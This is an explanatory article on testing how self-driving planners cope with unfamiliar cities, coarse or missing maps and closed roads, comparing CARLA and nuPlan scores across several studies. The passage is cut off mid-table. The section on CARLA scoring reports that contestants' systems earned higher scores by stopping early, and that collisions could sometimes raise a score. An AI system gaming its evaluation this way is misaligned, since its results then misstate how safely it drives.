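# Testing the robustness and reliability of self-driving systems trained on limited map data

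## What is tested, and what counts as a deviation from training

A self-driving system is software that turns sensor data, a map and a destination into steering, braking and acceleration. Its developers train or tune it on a limited number of places, and it later encounters roads, roadworks and weather that were absent from those places. To measure its robustness and reliability, testers run it in familiar situations and in situations that differ in some known way, then compare the results. Much of this work happens in simulators, where testers can put a wall across a road or a pedestrian in front of the car without endangering anyone.

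### The driving system and its maps

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the layout most driving systems use, which has three modules: perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of nearby road users and a description of the road. Prediction estimates where those road users will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses the vehicle's path, and a controller converts that path into steering and pedal commands. Some newer systems replace the modules with one neural network that turns camera images into a path, which is called end-to-end driving. When the planner is a trained network rather than hand-written code, researchers usually call it a policy.

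All of these modules can draw on a map. A high-definition (HD) map records road boundaries, lane dividers, crosswalks and the connections between lanes with centimetre accuracy. The robotaxi company Waymo maps each new area in detail, including lane markers, stop signs and curbs, before its cars drive there. The cars then match live sensor data to the map to work out their position, so they do not rely on GPS alone.

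A navigation map, or standard-definition map, is the kind a phone's route planner uses. It shows roads and junctions but little or nothing about lanes. OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, is the common free example. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a system that builds driving simulations from dashcam videos, uses OpenStreetMap. Lane widths, slip lanes and the curbs at turns are often missing from the map, so many streets meet as lines. A simulated car that makes a tight turn at these junctions leaves the mapped road surface even when it drives correctly, so *Dash2Sim* has to relax its rule against leaving the road.

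HD maps are better than navigation maps but scarce. *Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the popular HD map collections took months to build and cover only a few areas, whereas navigation maps cover most of the world. HD maps also go out of date. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a campus where construction had made several roads undrivable, which left the researchers without a reference map of that part. A system can try to work out the lanes from its own sensors as it drives instead of using an HD map, but sensors have a limited range and can be blocked by a lorry. *SEPT* (2025) therefore adds a navigation map as a rough guide to the road ahead, much as a human driver uses one.

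"Limited map data" can mean that a system trained in few places, or that it has to drive with a map that is coarse, old or missing, however many cities it trained in. The widely used nuPlan dataset illustrates the first case. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports that it contains 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A planner trained on nuPlan always has an HD map, but it has trained in only four cities. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of a public contest in the CARLA simulator, covers the second case. In the SENSORS track, a system receives sensor data and a list of waypoints that may be hundreds of metres apart, each with a command such as to turn left at the next intersection. The MAP track adds an HD map. More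 training cities would help with the first problem but do little for the second, which calls for better perception on board.

### Three ways to build a planner

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of human driving until its path comes close to the one the human took. The recordings show good driving, so they hold few examples of how to recover from a mistake. A small error puts the car in a position the recordings don't cover, where its next error tends to be larger, and the car drifts off course. The network can also learn to respond to a cue that merely accompanies the right action. If every construction cone in the training data stood in the car's own lane, the network may have learned to change lanes whenever it sees a cone. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a set of test routes for CARLA, checks for this by placing a cone in the adjacent lane, where the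 right response is to drive on.

Reinforcement learning lets the policy drive in a simulator and rewards it for progress, safety and comfort. Because the policy tries random actions during training, it often ends up off course and practises recovering. The method needs a lot of computation, and someone has to design a reward that favours the intended behaviour.

A rule-based planner follows hand-written logic. One example is PDM-Closed, the core of the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan contest. As Dauner and colleagues describe it, the program searches the map for the shortest sequence of lanes to the goal. It then combines three positions (the lane's centre line and one metre to either side) with five target speeds to form 15 candidate paths. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, scores the outcomes for collisions, progress and comfort, and drives the best one, or brakes hard if even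 that one would collide within two seconds. No candidate strays more than a metre from the centre line, so a lorry parked across the lane will block this planner indefinitely, even when the opposite lane is free.

These differences also affect how planners fail. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three types in unfamiliar cities. The imitation planners more often failed dangerously, while the rule-based planner mostly failed to make progress. The one reinforcement-learning planner's performance dropped least.

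### Robustness and reliability

A route is a start point, a destination and the road path between them. A run is one attempt at a route under one random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events. The simplest measure of performance is the success rate:

success rate = runs that reach the goal without a counted failure ÷ all runs

Reliability is how often the system succeeds over many start points, routes and repetitions. Robustness is how little its performance falls when one condition changes, and the usual way to express the fall is as a share of the original score:

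relative drop = (score before the change − score after it) ÷ score before the change

Two hypothetical systems each attempt 100 ordinary runs and 100 runs in which an obstacle blocks the lane. System A succeeds in 60 ordinary runs and 58 blocked ones. This relative drop of about 3% makes it robust to blocked lanes, but it is unreliable because it fails 40% of ordinary runs. System B succeeds in 98 ordinary runs and 49 blocked ones, so it is reliable in ordinary conditions but not robust to blocked lanes, which halve its success rate.

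A relative drop in score is meaningful only alongside the starting score, because a weak system has few points to lose. In Fail2Drive, the camera-only network TCP lost less than 1% of its driving score (a measure out of 100) when the situations changed, falling from 24.7 to 24.5. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives object positions directly from the simulator, lost 16.5% but still scored 73.3, about three times as much as TCP.

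### Five kinds of deviation

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in testing. Situations of the same kind as the training data are in-distribution, even if the system has never encountered them. For example, if a developer trains a system on some recordings from Boston and tests it on others, the held-out test set is still in-distribution because it covers the same city's streets and traffic. The deviations that matter for testing are larger than this and fall into five kinds.

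The first kind of deviation is a new location. Canevaro and colleagues ran planners trained on nuPlan's four cities in Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen and Berlin, where the scenes include pedestrian areas and car parks. The test was zero-shot, meaning the planners received no further training in the new cities.

A closed or blocked road is a deviation that can occur on the system's home streets. A closure is a road or lane that is on the map but currently closed to traffic, such as the campus roads under construction. A blockage is a physical obstacle. In some Fail2Drive scenes, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road, and the car should stop and wait.

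Degraded sensing makes the data less reliable without changing the road. Waymo (2020) says GPS works poorly in tunnels and between skyscrapers. Fog and darkness, both part of CARLA's contest, also degrade camera images.

In imperfect execution, the planner's commands may be correct, but the vehicle doesn't follow them exactly. For example, a crosswind might push it sideways, or a misaligned wheel might pull it to the left. Canevaro and colleagues simulate such faults by adding random errors to the commanded acceleration and steering rate.

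Finally, other road users may behave in unfamiliar ways. In one Fail2Drive scene, people walk slowly along the roadway itself, and the car has to stay a safe distance behind them. Standard CARLA training data rarely include this situation.

A single test can contain several of these deviations at once. Munich differs from Las Vegas in its street layout, number of cyclists and local driving habits, and Canevaro and colleagues leave to future work how much each difference contributes to the lower scores. Gerstenecker and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on pairs of routes at the same spot with the same traffic, where one route is ordinary and the other has a single change. They also run a privileged expert, a rule-based planner that reads the simulator's true state. It succeeded in 95% of the runs on the changed routes, so when another system fails on them, the reason is rarely that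 the task was impossible.

Whether a deviation should count against a system depends on its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is allowed to drive. Suppose a robotaxi may use city streets in any weather except snow. It has to deal with a hay bale on a city street, even if no hay bale appeared in training, because that situation is within its domain. Snow is outside the domain, so in snow the car should not set off, or should stop somewhere safe if it is already driving.

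### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the system's proposed path with a recording. The system never drives the car, so its errors cannot build up. In nuPlan's version, the car follows the human driver's recorded path, and the score depends on how far the proposed positions and headings are from the human's over the next three, five and eight seconds.

Open-loop results can be a very poor guide to how well a planner drives. Dauner and colleagues built a small network, PDM-Open, that receives only the lane's centre line and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles or pedestrians. It beat every other planner they compared at the open-loop task. Two of the other planners, GC-PGP and PDM-Hybrid, scored 83 and 84 out of 100 in open loop, but 59 and 93 when they had to drive with recorded traffic around them.

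In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next. Motional's nuPlan runs such tests in scenarios of up to 15 seconds, in two versions. In the non-reactive version, the simulator replays all other traffic from the recording, so a following car may hit a test vehicle that brakes earlier than the human driver did. In the reactive version, other vehicles adjust their speed to the gap ahead, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. In both versions, anything hidden from the recording car's sensors is missing from the simulation. As Canevaro and colleagues point out, a planner that leaves the recorded path may therefore drive through space that was occupied in reality, which makes it look safer than it is.

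CARLA simulates towns, traffic and weather, and generates the camera images and lidar data that a car would receive there, so it can test a complete driving system, including perception. nuPlan's standard tests give the planner a ready-made list of objects and an HD map, so they test only the planner, but in traffic that real people produced.

### The scores

CARLA's driving score for a route multiplies the percentage of the route completed, R, by an infraction penalty, P, that starts at 1 and shrinks with every offence:

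driving score = R × P, where P = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

The coefficients come from the current rules, version 2.1. The earlier version, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied factors together.

| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.1 (added) | Factor in 2.0 (multiplied) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
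| Collision with a static object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Failure to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Exceeding a scenario's time limit | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Suppose a system completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. The coefficients add to 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10, so P = 1 ÷ (1 + 1.10) = 0.476, and the driving score is 80 × 0.476 = 38.1. Under the old rules, P would be 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and the score would be 33.6. The same run would count as a failure in a success rate.

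The CARLA organisers changed the formula in March 2025 because contestants had found that they could score higher by stopping early. Under the old formula, a poor system that hit one vehicle in every tenth of the route would have scored 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 if it stopped after a fifth of the route, and 0.6 if it drove to the end. Under the new formula, it would score 8.3 for stopping and 12.5 for finishing. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so a paper that reports a driving score needs to state which version it used.

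A run ends immediately if the system strays more than 30 metres from the assigned route, takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, or triggers certain other events. The system then gets credit only for the distance it has covered. This penalises systems that rightly wait at a blockage, and in some cases a system can even score higher by colliding.

nuPlan's closed-loop score is harsher on safety. For each scenario it takes a weighted average of four values between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by four others:

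scenario score = (product of the multipliers) × (weighted sum ÷ sum of the weights)

The average covers time to collision (weight 5), progress compared with the human driver (5), obeying the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The multipliers cover collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving direction and making progress at all. One at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist sets the whole scenario to zero. So does leaving the drivable area by more than 30 centimetres, driving more than six metres against the traffic within a second, or covering less than a fifth of the human's distance. Hitting a single cone halves the score. (Motional's own table lists driving direction as a weighted term, but its text, like Dauner and colleagues, treats it as a multiplier.)

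A planner that makes 80% of the human's progress and brakes too sharply for comfort, but does everything else right, scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 0) ÷ 16 = 0.81. If it also hits a cyclist through its own fault, it scores 0. In CARLA, a run that completes the route and hits one pedestrian still scores 50 out of 100. The final nuPlan score is the mean over all scenarios, usually rescaled to 100, so a planner that scores 90 may have driven slightly too slowly in every scenario, or driven perfectly in nine out of ten and crashed in the rest.

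## Testing in towns and cities the system has not seen

A planner's nuPlan score depends heavily on where its test scenarios come from. Val14, nuPlan's standard validation set, draws on the same four cities as the training data, and Canevaro and colleagues see a high risk that its test locations overlap with the training locations. The five planners they ran score between 84 and 94 on Val14, but between 34 and 73 in five places outside the training data.

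### What counts as a new place

A tester can hold out anything from single frames to whole countries. Holding out larger units makes the test data less similar to the training data.

| Held-out unit | What the test still shares with training | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames | The same drive, a moment earlier or later | The system can fill gaps in a recording it knows |
| Whole drives | Often the same streets | It copes with different traffic on familiar streets |
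| A district | The city's road design, signs and driving habits | It can drive unfamiliar streets in a familiar city |
| A town or city | Usually the traffic rules | It copes with new layouts and local habits |
| A country | Little beyond the vehicle and its sensors | It also copes with different rules, such as driving on the left |

A district split needs a gap between the training and test areas. The gap should be at least as wide as the sensors' range, because a camera at the edge of the test district would otherwise capture training streets. Splitting by city or country avoids this problem but changes several things at once, as the comparison of Munich with Las Vegas showed.

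### How a random split leaks

Driving recordings consist of long series of nearly identical frames. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026), the simulator's autopilot drove at a target speed of 18 mph, about 8 metres per second, and the cameras took 20 frames per second, so at that speed consecutive frames were about 40 centimetres apart.

If a tester moved a random 30% of these frames into a test set, the frames just before and after a test frame would both be test frames in only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. The other 91% of test frames would have a training frame within 40 centimetres, and a network that had memorised that training frame would get the test frame right too.

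Kieto split each 30-second recording by time, with the first 70% going into the training set and the last 30% into the test set. Left turns, right turns and straight driving were counted separately. This split removes most of the near-duplicates between the two sets, but both still come from the same few hundred metres of road. Kieto says that the split tests the network on unseen moments from familiar routes, and uses it only to check how well the network fits the data.

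Holding out whole recordings would still leave some overlap between the training and test data. Kieto's program goes through every start point on the map and records the different manoeuvres possible at the next junction. A left turn and a right turn from the same start point share the entire approach to that junction, so if one recording were used for training and the other for testing, the same stretch of road would appear in both sets.

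Real driving datasets can include the same streets in both training and test data, because recording cars return to them. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2024), by Lilja and colleagues, measured this overlap in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two sensor datasets used to research online mapping, the task of working out the lanes from live sensor data. More than 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, and 40% of those in Argoverse 2, lay within five metres of a training sample. A network can do well on such samples by recognising the place and recalling its lanes, but this doesn't help on streets outside the training data. When the researchers redrew the splits to remove the overlap, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100.

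Before trusting a score, a tester can measure the distance from each test frame to the nearest training frame and report what share of test frames fall within a few metres. This requires only the position of each frame.

### From one simulated town to another

Training and test locations are easier to keep separate in a simulator, where each town is its own map. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the CARLA simulator in 2017, they trained driving systems in one town and tested them in another. Three studies from 2026 use the same approach, and their results range from near-perfect transfer to almost complete failure.

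Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, trained a reinforcement-learning policy in CARLA's Town05 and then ran it 100 times in each of eight towns, including Town05. It reached the goal in 99% of runs in Town05. In the new towns, its success rate was 98% in Town06, 97% in Town10, 94% in Town03, 93% in Town01, 83% in Town02, 78% in Town07 and 68% in Town04. The towns contained no other vehicles or pedestrians, so every collision was with scenery. In Town04, a quarter of the runs ended in a collision.

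Running a red light does not lower these success rates. Over the eight towns, the policy met 986 red lights and ran 347 of them. It also ran 71 of 176 on the streets it was trained on, so the weakness comes from its training, not from the new streets. Saleem and Kim count a completed run with one red-light violation and no other offence as a full success, while CARLA's current scoring rules would give it 71 points out of 100.

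*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) had much less success. During training, a vision-language model (a network that can describe images in words) assesses how dangerous the scene looks, and the method turns that assessment into a reward. The finished policy drives without the vision-language model. After training in Town 2, the policy completed 57% of runs there on ten routes it had not practised, but 3%, 10%, 7% and 3% of runs in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5. Each percentage covers 30 runs, with three separately trained copies of the policy each driving ten routes, so 3% is a single success.

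DriveVLM-RL, the policy developed by Huang and colleagues, completed the most runs in the training town but the fewest in the new towns. The two policies they compared it with, ChatScene-PPO and VLM-RL, each completed 40% of runs in the training town. Averaged over the four new towns, ChatScene-PPO completed 14.3%, VLM-RL 6.8% and DriveVLM-RL 5.8%. The gap between the last two is too small to mean much with so few runs, but DriveVLM-RL clearly lost its advantage in reaching its destination. Its collisions in the new towns were still slower, at about 5 km/h on average, compared with about 11 km/h for the other two.

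In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) gave their policy a task that is harder in one respect, which is that it must drive using a single front camera and no route information. They trained it on six routes each in Town05 and Town06, then tested it on six routes each in Town03 and Town04. The policy reached the goal in 36.6% of runs in Town03 and 85.6% in Town04, averaged over five separately trained copies.

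Khanzada and Kwon's policy is a world-model agent, which learns to predict what will happen next and practises driving in those predictions. They added two training tasks to make it less dependent on the training towns. One trains the agent to predict the general content of future camera views, as summarised by a separate image-recognition network. The other penalises internal features that reveal which of the two training towns the car is in. The table shows the results of using each task separately.

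| Version of the agent | Success in Town03 | Success in Town04 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 5.3% | 33.4% |
| With future-view prediction only | 12.5% | 53.4% |
| With the town penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With both | 36.6% | 85.6% |
| Standard agent with altered training images | 29.5% | 80.0% |

The version with only the town penalty barely moved, at about 1 km/h. It had evidently lost information it needed for driving. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images (last row) is a much simpler method, yet it produced most of the improvement. This suggests that the standard agent had relied heavily on how the training towns looked, as well as on how their roads were laid out.

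### Why the results differ so much

The three policies received very different information and faced different tests.

| | Saleem and Kim | Huang and colleagues | Khanzada and Kwon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training towns | Town05 | Town 2 | Town05 and Town06 |
| Route guidance | Next 10 waypoints | Next 15 waypoints, about 30 m ahead | None |
| View of the surroundings | Lidar distances in 64 directions, plus traffic-light state | Overhead picture drawn from the simulator's true state | One front camera |
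| Other traffic | None | 20 cars, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles, 20 pedestrians | None |
| Test routes | 100–150 m, sampled at random | 10 fixed routes per town | 6 fixed routes per town |
| Success in new towns | 68–98% | 3–10% | 36.6% and 85.6% |

The studies differ in too many ways to conclude firmly that any one row explains the last row, so the comparison below is an inference.

Waypoints can't be the main explanation, because Huang and colleagues' policy had them, along with a perfect overhead view, and did far worse in new towns than the camera-only policy, which had neither. The lack of route guidance may still have hurt Khanzada and Kwon's policy, because its inputs don't indicate which exit the test requires at a junction.

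Removing the lidar and retraining the policy barely changed CORAL's success rate in Town05, the town where it was trained, which fell from 99% to 98%. Saleem and Kim attribute this to the empty roads, where a car that follows its waypoints rarely needs to detect an obstacle. They ran this comparison only in Town05, so we don't know whether the lidar prevented collisions in Town04, where the car hit the scenery in a quarter of the runs.

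Traffic accounts for part of the gap. Huang and colleagues also varied the traffic in Town 2, and their policy's success rate was 70% on empty roads, 57% with the usual traffic and 33% with twice as many vehicles. ChatScene-PPO was far more sensitive to traffic, with its success rate falling from 90% on empty roads to 40% in the usual traffic. On empty roads in its training town, ChatScene-PPO comes fairly close to CORAL's results.

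But crashes into other road users can't explain most of the failures in the new towns. In Town 5, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 3% of runs and had 0.17 collisions per run. Under the rules, a run ends early if the car collides, stands almost still for 90 seconds, or strays more than three metres from the centre of the lane. So about 80% of the runs in Town 5, and about 70% in Town 1, must have ended for one of the last two reasons. Some of those cars may have been stuck behind traffic, but many probably failed to follow the road.

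Route length affects the success rate in Town 4. DriveVLM-RL drove 410 metres there in an average run but reached its destination in only 7% of runs. Many of its runs would probably have counted as successes on CORAL's routes, which are at most 150 metres long. Route length does not explain the results in Towns 3 and 5, where the average run ended after 96 metres and 76 metres respectively.

The remaining explanations are the form of the input and the variety of the training streets. Without lidar, CORAL's policy receives only 35 numbers, which describe the car's motion, the path ahead and the next traffic light. A left-hand bend in Town03 produces much the same numbers as one in Town05, so a new town gives the policy few unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues' policy was trained on overhead pictures, which show every difference in lane layout, from one compact town of single-lane roads.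 Together, these two factors are the most plausible explanation for most of the difference, although they don't account for every town.

The towns have no fixed order of difficulty. Town04 was the worst of the eight for CORAL and Town03 one of the better ones, while Khanzada and Kwon's policy did more than twice as well in Town04 as in Town03. Comparing two cross-town results therefore requires checking the routes, traffic and training towns as well as the test town. A direct comparison would mean running all three policies on the same routes, once with traffic and once without.

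### From Boston to Singapore

Real cities differ in traffic rules as well as layout. Drivers keep right in Boston and left in Singapore, so transfer between these two nuPlan cities is a demanding test. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by imitation in Boston and ran it in Singapore scenarios, where it reached its goal 42% of the time. They then adapted it with NOMAD, a method that uses a lane-level map of the new city but no recordings of local drivers, and success rose to more than 90%.

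The method builds a simulator from the Singapore map, the speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. A simple program places cars on the lanes and gives each one a destination. It makes eight traffic scenes for each of 3,200 pieces of map, or 25,600 in all. Copies of the same policy drive all the cars, which is called self-play, and the policy learns from what happens to each car. A car gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.

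Those rewards say nothing about driving like a human, so a policy that followed them alone could develop strange habits. Wang and colleagues guard against this by penalising departures from the Boston policy:

training objective = reward term − λ × D(old policy ‖ new policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged here over the time steps of a run. The weight λ sets how strongly the new policy is kept close to the old one. The order of the two policies matters. Suppose the old policy was equally likely to keep its speed or brake in some situation, and the new one keeps its speed 99% of the time. D is then 1.61. If instead the old policy kept its speed 99% of the time and the new one is equally likely to do either, D is only 0.64. The penalty is therefore fairly small when the new policy adds behaviour, but large when it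 drops something the human drivers in Boston often did.

The adapted policy also drove more like local drivers. Its score on a standard realism measure rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. The measure compares speeds, distances to other cars and road departures with those in recordings of human driving.

The comparison shows testers how much of the original failure came from a lack of practice on Singapore's roads. The adapted policy recovered most of the lost success without data from local drivers, so the map and simulated traffic must have provided much of the missing knowledge.

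The 90% success rate measures only whether the car comes close enough to its goal within a nine-second scenario. Collisions count against the policy in the realism measure instead. The policy also trained in a simulated Singapore before the test, so the result is not zero-shot. Because the method needs a lane-level map, it helps a developer with few training cities, but not one whose maps are coarse or out of date.

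A subtler problem is that choosing the final policy can require local data. Training produces a series of saved versions, and Wang and colleagues propose that developers pick the one with the best balance of success and realism. But measuring realism in Singapore requires recordings of people driving there, so a company with no local data could train the policy but couldn't choose a version in the same way. Khanzada and Kwon avoided this problem by choosing a version based only on results in the training towns, and any test that claims to be zero-shot should do the same.

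### Drone recordings as test scenarios

Canevaro and colleagues built their German scenarios and a further set from San Francisco using drone recordings. These recordings are suitable because they capture the whole scene, so the surrounding traffic is still complete when a planner leaves the path that the human took.

To make the recordings match nuPlan data, the researchers first converted each location's map into nuPlan's format, including lane boundaries, junctions and speed limits, so that the planners received the kind of map they were designed to use. They then cut the recordings into overlapping 18-second windows. The planner receives the first three seconds of each window as recent history and drives for the remaining 15.

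A drone recording has no test car, so the researchers had to choose one. Any car qualified if it moved faster than one metre per second at some point in the window and its outline never overlapped with another road user's. Each qualifying car became a separate scenario, in which the planner takes over that car and everyone else continues as recorded. The researchers then replayed the human driver's path in the simulator and discarded every scenario in which the human appeared to cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. A person inspected the remaining scenarios and corrected any wrongly assigned routes.

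This left 1,182 scenarios: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 180 in San Francisco and 101 in Berlin. The scenarios are not all independent, because neighbouring windows overlap by six seconds and one window can supply several test cars.

The table gives the results with recorded, non-reactive traffic.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | All new cities | Relative drop | San Francisco | Munich | Sindelfingen |
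|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 23% | 86.47 | 57.59 | 73.51 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.84 | 48.07 | 48% | 77.77 | 57.02 | 27.22 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 58% | 36.80 | 21.50 | 49.16 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with added rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 60% | 59.53 | 45.57 | 11.94 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 60% | 40.28 | 29.24 | 28.84 |
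| Human driver, replayed | – | 96.39 | 90.71 | 6% | 93.97 | 90.00 | 88.35 |

CaRL and PLUTO are one point apart on Val14, the home test, but 36 points apart in the new cities. The largest drop was in Sindelfingen, where PLUTO lost 87% of its home score. The Diffusion Planner did worst in Munich, where it lost 76%. Canevaro and colleagues attribute this loss to pedestrian situations that are missing from nuPlan's training data.

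San Francisco is a partial control because it is new to the planners but shares its traffic rules with three of the four training cities. Of the new cities, CaRL and PDM-Closed did best in San Francisco, as expected if part of the difficulty comes from German streets and driving habits. PlanTF and the Diffusion Planner did badly there too, so an unfamiliar American city was enough to degrade their driving.

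Sindelfingen has a large effect on the overall averages because it supplies 41% of the scenarios. PLUTO and the Diffusion Planner both average about 37, but if every city counted equally, PLUTO would score 46.9 and the Diffusion Planner 33.1. PLUTO's poor average comes mostly from one town. A benchmark that covers several places should therefore report each place separately, and readers should check what share of the scenarios comes from each place before ranking planners whose averages are close.

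### How the planners failed

Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners tend to fail dangerously and the rule-based planner cautiously. Their detailed figures support this only in part.

| Planner | Scenarios without an at-fault collision | Scenarios with at least a fifth of the human's progress | Average progress compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 89.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% |
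| PDM-Closed | 89.3% | 66.7% | 50.2% |
| Diffusion Planner | 78.9% | 63.3% | 48.7% |
| PLUTO | 89.0% | 52.7% | 39.1% |
| PlanTF | 86.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |

The Diffusion Planner stands out for collisions, which it caused in about one scenario in five. PLUTO was almost as safe as the rule-based planner, but it moved less. PlanTF made too little progress in 48% of scenarios and caused a collision in 14%. nuPlan gives a scenario a score of zero for either failure, so PlanTF lost most of its points by standing still or crawling. All four planners other than CaRL failed more often by making too little progress than by causing a collision.

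In one scene, a right turn with many pedestrians, the Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed kept driving and collided, PLUTO and CaRL yielded, and PlanTF failed to commit to the turn. On an empty road, the Diffusion Planner stopped for no visible reason. Most of the planners stayed behind parked vehicles, while CaRL passed them in the opposite lane. All the planners failed in the most crowded scene.

CaRL's advantage came almost entirely from keeping moving, since PDM-Closed caused collisions equally rarely. One likely reason is that CaRL practised recovering from its own mistakes during training. Another is that its training reward covers progress, safety and comfort, much like the nuPlan score, whereas the other learned planners were trained to imitate people and then scored on something slightly different. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations and includes only one planner trained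 with reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning in general transfers better.

The scores also depend on how the other cars behave. With reactive traffic, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.74 to 63.03, while CaRL's fell slightly to 70.27. CaRL caused collisions in 15.6% of these scenarios and PLUTO in 10.7%. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the simulated drivers leave larger gaps than real ones, which would help a hesitant planner. The replayed human's score fell from 90.71 to 71.63 because a recording can't respond to cars that now move differently. The human score is therefore a sensible upper reference only in the non-reactive test.

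### Looser limits in the new cities

The scores at home and in the new cities use the same formula with different limits. Canevaro and colleagues found that normal German driving counted as dangerous under nuPlan's usual limits. Under those limits, the replayed human driver's score in the new cities fell from about 90 to 65, mainly because the simulator reported safety violations in manoeuvres that had been safe in reality. On narrow, crowded streets, drivers pass closer to each other and briefly leave their lane to make room.

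The researchers therefore relaxed the limits. A car may go up to three metres beyond the mapped road surface, instead of 30 centimetres, before the scenario counts as a failure. It may travel ten metres against the traffic instead of six. The minimum time to collision falls from one second to half a second, and the comfort limits allow harder braking and acceleration.

Some adjustment was clearly necessary, since a test that gives a safe human driver 65 points measures the wrong thing. But the table now sets scores under strict limits in familiar places against scores under looser limits in unfamiliar ones. CaRL's fall from 93.87 to 72.57 would probably be larger if both tests used the strict limits. The looser limits may also favour planners that readily use the opposite lane, as CaRL does, over those that never leave their own, because they allow more driving against the traffic.

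Dividing each planner's score by the human's in the same place gives a rough correction. CaRL reaches 97% of the human score on Val14 and 80% in the new cities. PDM-Closed falls from 96% to 53%, and the Diffusion Planner from 93% to 41%. The planners stay in the same order and the drops remain large, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of limits. The correction is imperfect because the looser limits may not help a planner as much as they help a human. Scoring every planner under both sets of limits in both places would be better, and it requires no new driving if the simulator has saved the paths.

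## Closing roads on the route and forcing detours

When a whole street closes, a driving system has to find another route. The difficulty depends on when information about the closure reaches the system.

### One street removed from a small grid

For route planning, a street network is a graph, meaning a set of intersections joined by streets of known length. A tester can delete a street from the simulated world, the system's map, or both. In the grid below, the lengths are in metres and the car has to drive from A to F.

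```
A --100-- B --100-- C
|         |         |
200       150       100
|         |         |
D --100-- E --100-- F
```

With every street open, the shortest path is A–B–C–F, at 300 metres. The tester then closes the street between C and F.

In a known-closure test, the tester removes the street from both the world and the map before departure. The shortest remaining path is A–B–E–F, at 350 metres. The system passes if it plans a route without the closed street and arrives after driving about 350 metres. The test mainly checks that a map update reaches the planner.

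In a discovered-closure test, the street is closed in the world but still open on the map. The car drives 200 metres to C, finds the street closed, and has to go back to B and on through E, for a total of 550 metres. To pass, it must recognise the closure, stay out of the street, turn back without help and reach its destination. Deployed robotaxis have failed the first step by not recognising that ramps were closed. A system can also recognise the closure but fail to record it. When it gets back to B, it then returns to C, because the old map still shows 200 metres to F through C and 250 metres through E.

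In a forced-detour test, every street stays open, but the tester takes control at one intersection and sends the car the wrong way. Suppose that at B the tester turns the car towards E. The goal is 100 metres beyond E, and the system passes if it plans a new route from E and reaches the goal after 350 metres in total. If it returned to its original route, it would drive 600 metres.

| Test | C–F in the world | C–F on the car's map | Best possible drive | Length |
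|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Open | Open | A–B–C–F | 300 m |
| Known closure | Closed | Closed | A–B–E–F | 350 m |
| Discovered closure | Closed | Open | A–B–C–B–E–F | 550 m |
| Forced detour at B | Open | Open | A–B–E–F | 350 m |

A tester should compare each drive with the best that a system with the same information could do. Compared with the 350-metre drive, the 550-metre one would appear 57% too long, but only because the car lacked information it was never given. The tester also has to check that a route remains. If E–F closed as well, no road would lead to F, and the correct result would be for the car to stop safely and report that it can't reach the destination.

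### A model that learned Manhattan from lists of turns

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely reported forced-detour experiment that did not use a car. The paper examines whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, can learn a city's streets from turn-by-turn directions. This is an extreme case of limited map data because the model never receives a map.

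Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example consists of an origin, a destination, the moves between them as compass directions such as north or south-west, and an end marker. They made three sets of routes and trained separate models on each to predict the next item in the sequence.

| Training routes | How the researchers made them | Number of routes | Size of the model they analysed |
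|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest path between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014 | 2.9 million | 117 million parameters |
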